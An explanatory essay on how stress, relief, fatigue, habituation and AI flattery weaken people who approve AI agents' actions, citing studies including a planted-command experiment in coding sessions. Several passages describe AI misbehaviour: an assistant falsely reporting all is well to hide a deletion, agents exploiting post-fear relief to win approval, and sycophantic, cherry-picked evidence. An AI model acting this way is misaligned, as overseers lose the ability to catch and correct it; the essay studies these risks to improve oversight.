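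Psychologists have also proposed that stress makes people fall back on habit. This would be a serious problem in an approval queue, where the habit is to click "approve". In two influential experiments, Schwabe and Wolf (2009, 2010) taught participants which symbols brought them chocolate milk or orange juice, then had them eat chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Unstressed participants switched away from the flavour they had just eaten, but stressed participants kept choosing it.

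More recent evidence is much weaker. Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated both experiments with 80 and 95 participants. Stressed people again failed to switch, but unstressed people also failed, so the comparison could not show whether stress strengthens habits. Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, trained 129 people to press particular keys in response to pictures, then asked for different responses. The old habits interfered equally in stressed and unstressed people.

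*Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* found signs in behaviour and brain activity that stress makes people rely less on outcomes and more on practised responses, depending on the amount of training. It also notes that a lasting human habit may take thousands of responses to form. Zwosta and colleagues gave people 98 rounds of practice with each picture, while a busy approver might click "approve" thousands of times in a few weeks. Laboratory experiments therefore provide little evidence about habits as strong as the approver's.

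Stress can sometimes help with a quick decision about a single threat. In *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?*, police officers went through a stressful experience and then decided whether to shoot armed and unarmed men in a computer simulation. Those whose cortisol rose more made fewer errors. The size of the rise was not randomly assigned, so some other difference between the officers might explain the result. The improvement was greatest for armed black men, the targets that social stereotypes present as most threatening. A greater readiness to shoot could explain that part of the result, even if the officers got no better at telling armed men from unarmed ones.

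### How nuclear engineers put a number on stress

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants estimate how often operators will make mistakes. One of their methods, SPAR-H, multiplies a base error rate by factors for conditions such as stress, available time and training. Its current manual, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, sets the base rate at 1 in 100 for working out what is wrong and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. High stress doubles these rates, and extreme stress multiplies them by five.

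If an operator has to diagnose a fault and then close the right valve, the chance of failing at either step is roughly the sum of the two error rates.

| Stress | Multiplier | Wrong diagnosis | Wrong action | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| High | 2 | 2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Extreme | 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |

Other conditions can matter more than stress. If the operator also has barely enough time, which has a multiplier of 10, the chance of a wrong diagnosis rises to 0.01 × 5 × 10, or 50%. If the problem is also highly complex, another factor of five raises the result to an impossible 250%. For cases with three or more adverse conditions, the manual therefore uses a formula that multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, which gives 72% here.

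These figures look more precise than the evidence behind them. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traced most of them to a 1983 handbook for an older method called THERP. Where the handbook had no suitable figure, SPAR-H's developers used expert judgment. According to the handbook, there was little data on extreme stress because such research is difficult and raises ethical problems. Its error rate for diagnosis under extreme stress was 25%, five times SPAR-H's. It also had larger stress multipliers for novices than for skilled operators, but SPAR-H used only the figures for skilled operators.

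The method's history raises another doubt. The first version, from 1995, treated complexity, stress and workload as a single factor that multiplied errors by at most five, as long as there was enough time. The 1999 revision separated stress from complexity but let each multiply errors by five, so together they can now multiply errors by 25. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not be independent and that their effects may not really multiply. The NRC has since developed another method, IDHEAS-ECA, and its report on that method includes the human error data needed for the calculations.

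SPAR-H's multipliers are a poor guide to the error rate of someone overseeing an AI system, who may have neither a nuclear operator's training nor detailed written procedures. They also do not distinguish a missed danger from a needless stop. But the method shows how an organisation can include the operator's condition in a safety estimate instead of assuming she always performs at her best.

### Steadiness and reassurance

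Calm is a state of low arousal without distress. If stress impairs an overseer's search for answers, calming her seems helpful, but "calming" can mean two things. *Steadiness* is low arousal with attention intact, and *reassurance* is a lowered estimate of danger. An experienced responder may be steady but not reassured, reading the logs slowly and methodically while believing that a break-in is probably under way. Someone who has just heard that the alarm was a drill may be reassured but not yet steady, with her hands still shaking.

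Steadying an overseer should improve her sensitivity, while reassuring her should raise her threshold for stopping an action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stress has reduced the alert reviewer's sensitivity from 2 to 1.5 and left her threshold at 1.0, so that she catches 6.9 of the 10 dangerous actions on average instead of 8.4. If an AI system steadies her and her sensitivity returns to 2, she catches 8.4 again. If it only reassures her and her threshold rises to 1.5, she catches 5. If it does both, she catches 6.9, the same as when she was stressed, but she stops fewer safe actions and probably feels much better.

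Low arousal doesn't guarantee attention either. THERP treats both too little and too much arousal as causes of error, while SPAR-H leaves out too little arousal. An overseer can also be quiet because a long shift has exhausted her, and her judgment may then be unsteady.

Steadiness and reassurance may be hard to separate in practice. In *Judgment Under Emotional Certainty and Uncertainty* (2001), Tiedens and Linton compared emotions that come with certainty to emotions that come with uncertainty. In three of their four experiments, people feeling emotions that come with certainty relied more on stereotypes and on whether a message came from an expert, and paid less attention to the quality of arguments. The pleasantness of the emotions did not fully explain this difference. Contentment usually comes with certainty, so a contented overseer may examine an agent's reasoning less closely, especially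 if she regards the agent as the expert. Calm should be safer when she is still unsure what has happened.

In six experiments reported in *Relaxation Increases Monetary Valuations* (Pham, Hung and Gorn, 2011), relaxed people put a higher value on products than people in an equally pleasant but less relaxed state. The relaxed participants also seemed to think about the products more abstractly. A relaxed overseer might likewise think of a request as "keeping the service running" and pay less attention to which files it would overwrite. This is an inference, because the experiments concerned the value of products, not the danger of actions.

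But a relaxing experience does not always affect risk-taking. *How virtual urban green spaces influence stress and risk-taking* compared people who watched an immersive video of a city park, people who watched one of a highway, and a control group. All three groups took about the same amount of risk in the balloon game. If that holds for oversight, an overseer may be able to take a quiet break without becoming more lenient.

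### When fear suddenly ends

The moment just after a fright may be riskier than the calm that follows. Dolinski and Nawrat (1998), in *“Fear-Then-Relief” Procedure for Producing Compliance*, reported four field experiments and one laboratory experiment. Some drivers found what looked like a parking ticket on their car, then saw that it was an advertisement. Some jaywalkers heard what sounded like a police officer's whistle, then found that it wasn't one. People whose fear had just ended were more likely to agree to fill in a long questionnaire or give money to an orphanage.

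The usual explanation is that sudden relief leaves people briefly mindless, so they respond to a request without thinking it through. In *Two for the seesaw*, Dolinski reviews later research and reports that relief increases compliance with commands and suggestions as well as requests. In two further field studies, relief followed by an argument for agreeing also increased compliance. In the experiment in *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking*, people took more risks once the threat of an electric shock had passed.

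Giving money to an orphanage is harmless, and the drivers and jaywalkers had no duty to check the requests. An overseer has a duty to look for problems, which might protect her. But if relief makes people stop thinking a request through, it interferes with her job. An agent could benefit from this without planning to. Suppose it reports a serious failure, says two minutes later that it has fixed it, and then asks permission to make related changes. Each message might be accurate and sent for a good reason, but the request would still arrive just as her fear ended.

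### When an AI system calms a panicking operator

Suppose customer records start disappearing from a company's database. The operator on duty panics and begins opening and closing windows at random, and an AI assistant tries to calm her down. The experiments on stress and relief did not involve AI systems, so we can only infer how far they apply to her.

Calming her helps if panic is preventing her from finding the cause. The assistant could put the options in order, show which records are affected and keep track of what she has already checked. Stress impairs working memory and the search through alternatives, and this help would support both without suggesting that the danger is smaller than she thinks. It might also move her from a threat state to a challenge state by giving her the means to cope.

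Telling her that the deletion has stopped is different, because it is a claim about the danger. If it is true and she can check it, she should be less alarmed. The case is harder when she has only the assistant's word for it. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that records are still disappearing. If the assistant would say they had stopped in 95% of cases where that was true and 20% of cases where it was false, hearing it should reduce her estimate to about 12%. But if training has made the assistant so inclined to comfort people that it would say so in 95% of cases either way, her estimate should stay at 40%, even though the words might calm her just as much.

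An assistant's reassurance is least reliable when the assistant may have caused the problem. A mistake that led it to delete records could also lead it to report that everything is fine, and an assistant trying to hide the deletion would report the same thing. The overseer's alarm is then one of the few things still prompting her to check independently.

SPAR-H's figures allow a rough estimate of the benefits and risks of calming an operator. If the danger is real and calming her reduces her stress from extreme to normal, her chance of making an error falls from 5.5% to 1.1%. That gain disappears if calming her also leads her to ignore more than about 1 in 22 real emergencies. With THERP's figure of 25% for diagnosis errors under extreme stress, the threshold is about 1 in 4. Whether calming her is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how much panic raises her chance of error, which is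 the figure with the least supporting data.

She may also be less steady than she feels. Even if the assistant calms her within five minutes, her cortisol could peak half an hour after the alarm, when she may be deciding whether to restore the database herself or let the assistant do it. If the assistant asks to restore it immediately after comforting her, sudden relief could make her more likely to agree, even though she still does not know why the records disappeared.

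## Fatigue

Panic is rare in most oversight work. On an ordinary day, an approver reads one routine request after another, and the more likely problem is that she stops reading them carefully. People call this fatigue, but the word covers at least four things.

| Kind of fatigue | Cause | When it appears | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | Too little sleep | After one bad night or several short ones | Sleep |
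| Vigilance decrement | Watching for rare signals | Often within half an hour | A break or a different task |
| Depletion of willpower (disputed) | Earlier decisions or acts of self-control | Within minutes or hours | Rest, perhaps food |
| Habituation | Repeated requests that turn out to be harmless | After dozens of requests, or over months | Possibly not rest |

Writers often cite evidence about one kind of fatigue as if it applied to another. Sleep helps a sleepy approver, but an approver who has clicked "approve" 3,000 times this month may click it again out of habit even when well rested.

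### Short sleep and long watches

The evidence on sleep loss is strong. In 2003, Van Dongen and colleagues limited healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for two weeks. Those who got six hours or less became as impaired on some mental tests as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep, but were largely unaware of it. An overseer who is unaware of her impairment would have no reason to correct for it. An AI system has little control over how long she sleeps, unless it raises alarms at night.

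The longer people keep watch for rare signals, the fewer they detect, an effect called the vigilance decrement. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

Later researchers studied whether people on watch miss more over time because they become less able to detect signals or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Raja Parasuraman found in 1979 that sensitivity fell when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In other tasks, detections declined mostly because people demanded more evidence before responding. Someone scanning a fast stream of agent logs for breaches of a policy she has memorised is doing the first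 kind of task. An approver can still misjudge a request, but she can't miss one by looking away, because each request waits for her answer.

### The parole judges

The best-known evidence that making decisions wears people out comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with a snack break and a lunch break. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break.

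Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions drain people's mental resources, so judges fall back on the easier option of leaving things as they are. Refusing did seem easier, since it took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for a favourable ruling, and the written verdicts were about half as long. If this explanation is right, tired overseers would let more dangerous requests through rather than become stricter, because the easy option in an approval queue is usually to approve.

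Weinshall-Margel and Shapard soon questioned whether the order of cases was random. They interviewed people involved in the hearings and argued that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for this.

*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) offers an explanation that does not depend on fatigue. Favourable rulings take longer, so a sensible judge who expects the next case to be long will leave it until after lunch if the break is near. The last places in a session then go to short cases, which are mostly refusals, and the first places after the break go to long ones. Glöckner simulated a judge who worked this way and never tired, and the share of favourable rulings fell about as steeply as in the real data. When the simulated judge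 could not predict how long the next case would take, a drop of roughly 15% remained because the original analysis had left out the last 5% of cases in each session.

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, analyzed newly collected data from the same setting. Judges again refused more requests as they got further from their last break, but the pattern was weaker. Meier and colleagues tested several of Glöckner's predictions, compared prisoners with and without lawyers, and concluded that neither objection explained most of the effect. The judges may well have become harsher as a session went on. But the originally reported fall from 65% to nearly zero probably overstates the change, and hunger or a bad mood, rather than fatigue, could have caused it.

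### Is willpower a limited fuel?

The explanation that Danziger and colleagues favoured belongs to the theory of ego depletion, in which self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. In a typical experiment, some participants do a task that demands self-control and others do an easier version. Everyone then does a second demanding task, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse on it.

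Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that their earlier meta-analysis of published studies found an effect of 0.62 standard deviations. When another team corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the estimate fell close to zero. In 2016, Hagger and Chatzisarantis led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people, which found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15).

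One objection is that the replication may not have depleted anybody. In the original version of the task, people got used to crossing out every "e" in a text and then had to follow complicated rules about which ones to leave. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that the replication kept the complicated rules but skipped the first stage, so people had no habit to overcome.

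Later replications with other tasks found slightly larger effects. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) tested 1,775 people in 12 laboratories and found an effect of 0.10. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* found no effect in its planned analyses, but an exploratory analysis of the full sample found an effect of 0.08, which seemed larger in people who reported more fatigue. With an effect of 0.10, a randomly chosen "depleted" person would do worse than a randomly chosen undepleted one about 53% of the time. That effect is too small to be a basis for setting an overseer's working hours, but these experiments were short, and a full day of decisions might affect people more.

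### A full day of decisions

Studies of doctors seem to show that fatigue affects judgment. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on, and more opioids for back pain towards the end of the day. Prescribing is often the quicker way to finish an appointment. But patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come in the morning, which could also explain the pattern.

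Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, using a dataset of 231,076 calls and a plan that a journal had accepted before they saw the data. Nurses on the line rate how urgently each patient needs care. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just arrived, and both groups take calls from the same queue more or less at random. The nurses finishing their shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while the new arrivals had been there for about half an hour and had taken four.

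The two groups made nearly the same decisions. Andersson and colleagues had predicted that tired nurses would give their own most common rating more often and would rate calls as more urgent, to be safe. In the 9,648 calls from the overlap, the two groups' urgency ratings differed by 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break, and the small differences were in the opposite direction to the prediction. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

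The same data would have supported decision fatigue if the researchers had looked only at the time of day. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 a.m. and to 21.1% around midnight, probably because different people call at night.

This is good evidence against a general decline in judgment over a normal working day, but it leaves some doubt. Andersson and colleagues did not ask the nurses how tired they were or check whether their ratings were correct. The nurses also used software that guided them through each patient's symptoms, which may have kept their work steady, whereas an approver often has only a line of code and two buttons. The nurses rated about 16% of calls as needing immediate care, so unlike people who see mostly false alarms, they had regular reminders that the next call might be serious.

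Sleep loss and the vigilance decrement remain reasons to worry about overseers, but the idea that each decision uses up a store of willpower is not. Habituation does not depend on that idea, and it is the kind of fatigue for which there is direct evidence from people reviewing AI systems.

### A planted command in 1,053 coding sessions

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual mode, it asks the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, and reports that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

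Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

A 97% approval rate would be fine if 97% of requests were safe, so Anthropic's experiment with a known danger is more informative. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

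Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these figures to justify making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 14. In this mode, an automated check reviews commands in place of the user. In October, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had stopped.

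The company had a commercial interest in this result, since it also reports that business customers using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. It compared the check with ordinary clicking, not with careful review. In its earlier article, the company conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and in the August article it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in his response, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that confirmation fatigue is real. He wanted more independent confirmation of a separate claim, that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

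Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused *harmless* commands, so the results cannot separate their sensitivity (how well they told safe commands from dangerous ones) from their threshold for refusing. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, the share of all permission requests that users reject, their sensitivity early in a session would be about 0.9 and their threshold about 1.9. The later fall to 5% could equally mean that their sensitivity dropped to about 0.2 or that it stayed the same while their threshold rose to about 2.6.

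### Why the testers missed it

Tiredness from the session can explain only a small part of the failure. The testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on and about 95% later, so tiredness from the session added at most 12 percentage points. They might have arrived tired, though, or with a years-long habit of clicking through prompts.

Some approvers don't understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. This explanation fits Anthropic's experiment less well if the planted command was as clearly dangerous as the company says.

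Habituation fits the evidence better than fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, and some skipped review when they were short of time. The gap between the rates at which users reject permission requests (3%) and plans (39%) is weak evidence for habituation too. Someone who was simply tired should be careless about both, but people can also reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, and few have preferences about how an agent lists the files in a folder.

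An overseer who was neither tired nor habituated could still make many of the same misses because danger is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group traced this low-prevalence effect mainly to the response criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target.

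Some of this shift is reasonable. The alert reviewer in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 2, and a threshold of 1.0 was best for her when 1 action in 100 was dangerous. If dangerous actions become rarer and she weighs the two kinds of mistake as before, her best threshold rises.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Best threshold | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 84% |
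| 1 in 1,000 | 2.2 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 10% |

In the last row, she catches about as few dangerous actions as the testers did, even though she is fully awake and makes the best use of what she sees. The rarity of dangerous actions could also explain the decline within a session, because each harmless request is a little more evidence that the next one will be harmless.

People refuse more often when there is more to refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people without a software background approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Participants blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. They were not especially thorough, spending less than eight seconds on each action. But Yan's study differs from Anthropic's in too many ways to isolate the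 effect of how often there is something to refuse. The sessions were short, the actions were in plain language, and overstepping was not always dangerous. For example, 12% of participants refused to let the assistant phone the airport, and 79% refused to let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and less reason to read each command. Harmful actions still get past real users, who do have something to lose. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures don't show what share of dangerous requests the users caught, and people who choose different modes may be doing different work.

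Finally, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who did not. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and catch 25% of dangerous commands throughout the session, while the other 40% hurry and catch 5% throughout. Early in a session, the group catches 17%. If only the hurried testers get through more than 50 prompts, the rate falls to 5%, even though no tester has become less careful. Glöckner raised a similar objection to the parole study, since sessions with many decisions tend to be those in which the decisions were quick.

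Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the timing of the planted command or how many testers saw it after 50 prompts. If 40 did, the 5% is two people, and a 95% confidence interval would extend to about 17%. If 300 did, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

A better experiment would show every tester at least 60 prompts and place the dangerous command at a random position. Giving some testers a rest beforehand would help separate tiredness from habituation, and varying the number of dangerous commands would measure the effect of rarity.

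### Changes over several months

Following the same people over time removes some of the uncertainty about which reviewers continue through a long session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects, with 11,429 reviews in total over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the second half, and 28% approved less often.

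The reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last. Over a similar period, the approval rate for code written by *humans* in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

A change that builds up over months is unlikely to be tiredness, which a night's sleep should relieve. It could be habituation, or the reviewers could have learned that the agents' code deserved more trust. Yu and colleagues would expect justified trust to leave the depth of inspection unchanged, and they favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. This argument is not very strong, because good code needs fewer comments and a reviewer who has reason to trust an agent might sensibly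 spend less time on its work. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the code improved, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if it did.

The reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think this was because the code waited longer in the queue, rather than because reviewers spent more time examining it.

### A model of limited attention

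If attention declines with the number of requests, sending an overseer more of them could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this possibility. An automated guard gives each of an agent's proposed actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones through, and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability *r* is her chance of catching a dangerous action that reaches her. It is 1 until her load, the number of actions she has reviewed, passes her capacity *C*. After that,

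*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (load − *C*)).

An overseer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. Her reliability then falls by 0.02 with each review, reaching 0.6 at the 45th and the minimum of 0.2 at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. A dangerous action can get through if the guard allows it or if a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions to the reviewer reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

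| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Under the formula, the reviewer is more reliable when she sees fewer actions. If her capacity is 25 and she sees all 125 actions, her average reliability is 48%. If she sees only 80 of them (64%), it rises to 65%. But this helps only if the guard is good at choosing which 45 to leave out. If it chose them at random, about 59% of the danger would get through, compared with about 52% if she reviewed everything. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five, so skipping a review helps only when the action is much less likely than average to be dangerous.

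These results come from a simulation in which Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. Escalating everything will turn out to be a mistake in any model where reviewers' reliability falls steeply enough and the guard is reasonably good. Turan acknowledges this, calls the finding a modelling result, and proposes a study to fit the curve to real reviewers.

Some of the other assumptions are also unrealistic for approval queues. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, so danger is common and the low-prevalence effect does not arise. The reviewer never recovers, even after a break. She also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. For reviewers like them, fewer requests could at best restore their already poor reliability.

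## Flattery

Many AI systems praise the people who use them, so an agent may praise the approver who works with it all day. If the agent tells her that she has a sharp eye for risk, she learns nothing about the next command, but she may feel surer of herself when she reads it.

### Praise, agreement and warmth

Flattery is one form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users whether or not this is warranted. If an approver writes that a change to a database looks safe, the agent's reply might contain any of the following.

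| Part of the reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Agreement | It confirms that the change is safe |
| Warmth | It uses a friendly tone, whatever the content |
| Deserved praise | It tells her she was right to insist on a backup yesterday, because the backup saved the data |
| Flattery | It tells her she has excellent judgment, and would have done so whatever she had written |

Flattery and deserved praise can use the same words. The difference is whether she would have received the praise anyway.

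People usually flatter for a purpose, such as winning a promotion. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, trace AI flattery to training that favours agreement over accuracy, so it needs no motive. They also point out that AI flattery usually happens in private. If a manager falls for an employee's compliments, colleagues may notice, but normally nobody else reads an approver's conversation with her AI agent.

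Flattery could weaken oversight by making the approver more confident in her own judgment. She would then stop checking sooner and decide with less information, which would lower her sensitivity. Flattery could also increase her trust in the agent, so that she expects its requests to be safe and demands more evidence of danger before refusing one. Or she might see the danger and still be reluctant to refuse an agent that has praised her.

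### Early experiments

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reported an experiment in which 41 people did a cooperative task with a computer. Some received praise they believed reflected their work, some received praise they knew had nothing to do with it, and the rest received neutral feedback. Even those who knew the praise was empty felt better and rated the computer more highly than those who got neutral feedback. But the groups were small, and people who like a computer won't necessarily obey it.

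*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. This is some evidence that people feel they owe a machine something, though the experiment tested useful help, not compliments.

In one of Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta's experiments on obviously insincere flattery, 55 students read a leaflet in which a fictional department store flattered them blatantly. The researchers measured the students' instant and considered reactions to the store, then asked about their attitudes and shopping intentions again three days later. According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where the two did the research, people consciously discount flattery that is clearly bogus, but some of its positive effect remains. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*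 adds that the instant reaction had more influence on what followed than the considered one. So an approver who dismisses an agent's compliments as insincere might still be a little more inclined to go along with the agent. But the students were choosing where to shop and, unlike an approver, had no duty to look for problems.

### Advice about personal conflicts

The best-known experiments on modern chatbots concern quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by comparing 11 AI models with people, and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. Even when users of an online forum had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time.

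Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people would blame them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system for eight rounds. Those whose system endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, a 25% increase. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, endorsement increased participants' ratings of being in the right by 43% and 62%.

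These judgments depended on whether the reply took the person's side. A friendly, human-like tone made no significant difference, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a human. The results are therefore evidence about the effects of agreement, and only indirectly about the effects of praise.

The experiments also compared against a system that disapproved, with no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition is hard to design because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval.

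Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, avoided this problem by comparing AI advice with no advice. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when it supported the user's leaning than when it opposed it. Yet talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings, bringing the two sides closer by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite.

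This is probably because even a flattering chatbot supplied useful information. Answers to questions with a correct solution became slightly more accurate. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, it shifted people's views less, but it still did not leave them more divided than people who received no advice. Sycophancy therefore did harm in this experiment, but the benefit of the advice outweighed it.

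That may not reassure someone who approves an agent's requests. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot had no stake in the decisions and often mentioned the other side, whereas an agent asking for permission has already chosen an action and may give no argument against that action.

### Does praise itself make people overconfident?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political issues such as gun control with chatbots. Sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were also more likely to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence.

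The third experiment, with 1,183 participants, best separates praise from agreement. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that some chatbots supplied facts for or against the user's view, and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the rise in certainty. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

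*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how one-sided evidence can mislead even a perfectly logical person. The study's 557 participants had to work out a rule from sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". A chatbot that then offers 8, 10, 12 seems to confirm the guess, although those numbers fit both rules.

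| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chose numbers that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Chose numbers that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, without special instructions | 5.9% |

People using the ordinary chatbot had the lowest success rate, at 5.9%, compared with 11.8% for people using the explicitly sycophantic version, which was instructed to praise them. With about 100 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The two versions inflated people's confidence by about the same amount.

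The same thing could happen in an approval queue, even if the agent never compliments the approver. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a script touches only test data, and tells the agent so. She then asks for some log entries, assuming that a typical entry would show test data 95% of the time if the script touches only test data and 50% of the time if it doesn't. After three entries that show test data, her estimate should rise to 87%. But if the agent picked those entries to match what she had said, they would look the same in either case, so her estimate should have stayed at 50%.

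### Does flattery increase trust?

Cheng and colleagues found that people placed 6 to 9% more trust in an AI system that took their side than in one that criticised them. Other experiments found the reverse. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), people answered factual questions using either standard ChatGPT or a version built to be sycophantic. Those with the sycophantic version reported trusting it less and relied on it less when they had a choice. They could check its answers, which is harder with advice about a quarrel.

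People may also become suspicious when flattery is too obvious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either praised them or kept a neutral tone, and either shifted towards their opinion or stayed balanced. Shifting towards their opinion made the chatbot seem more authentic and increased trust when its tone was neutral, but had the opposite effect when it also praised them. An agent that agrees with its overseer in a neutral tone may therefore be harder to resist than one that adds praise.

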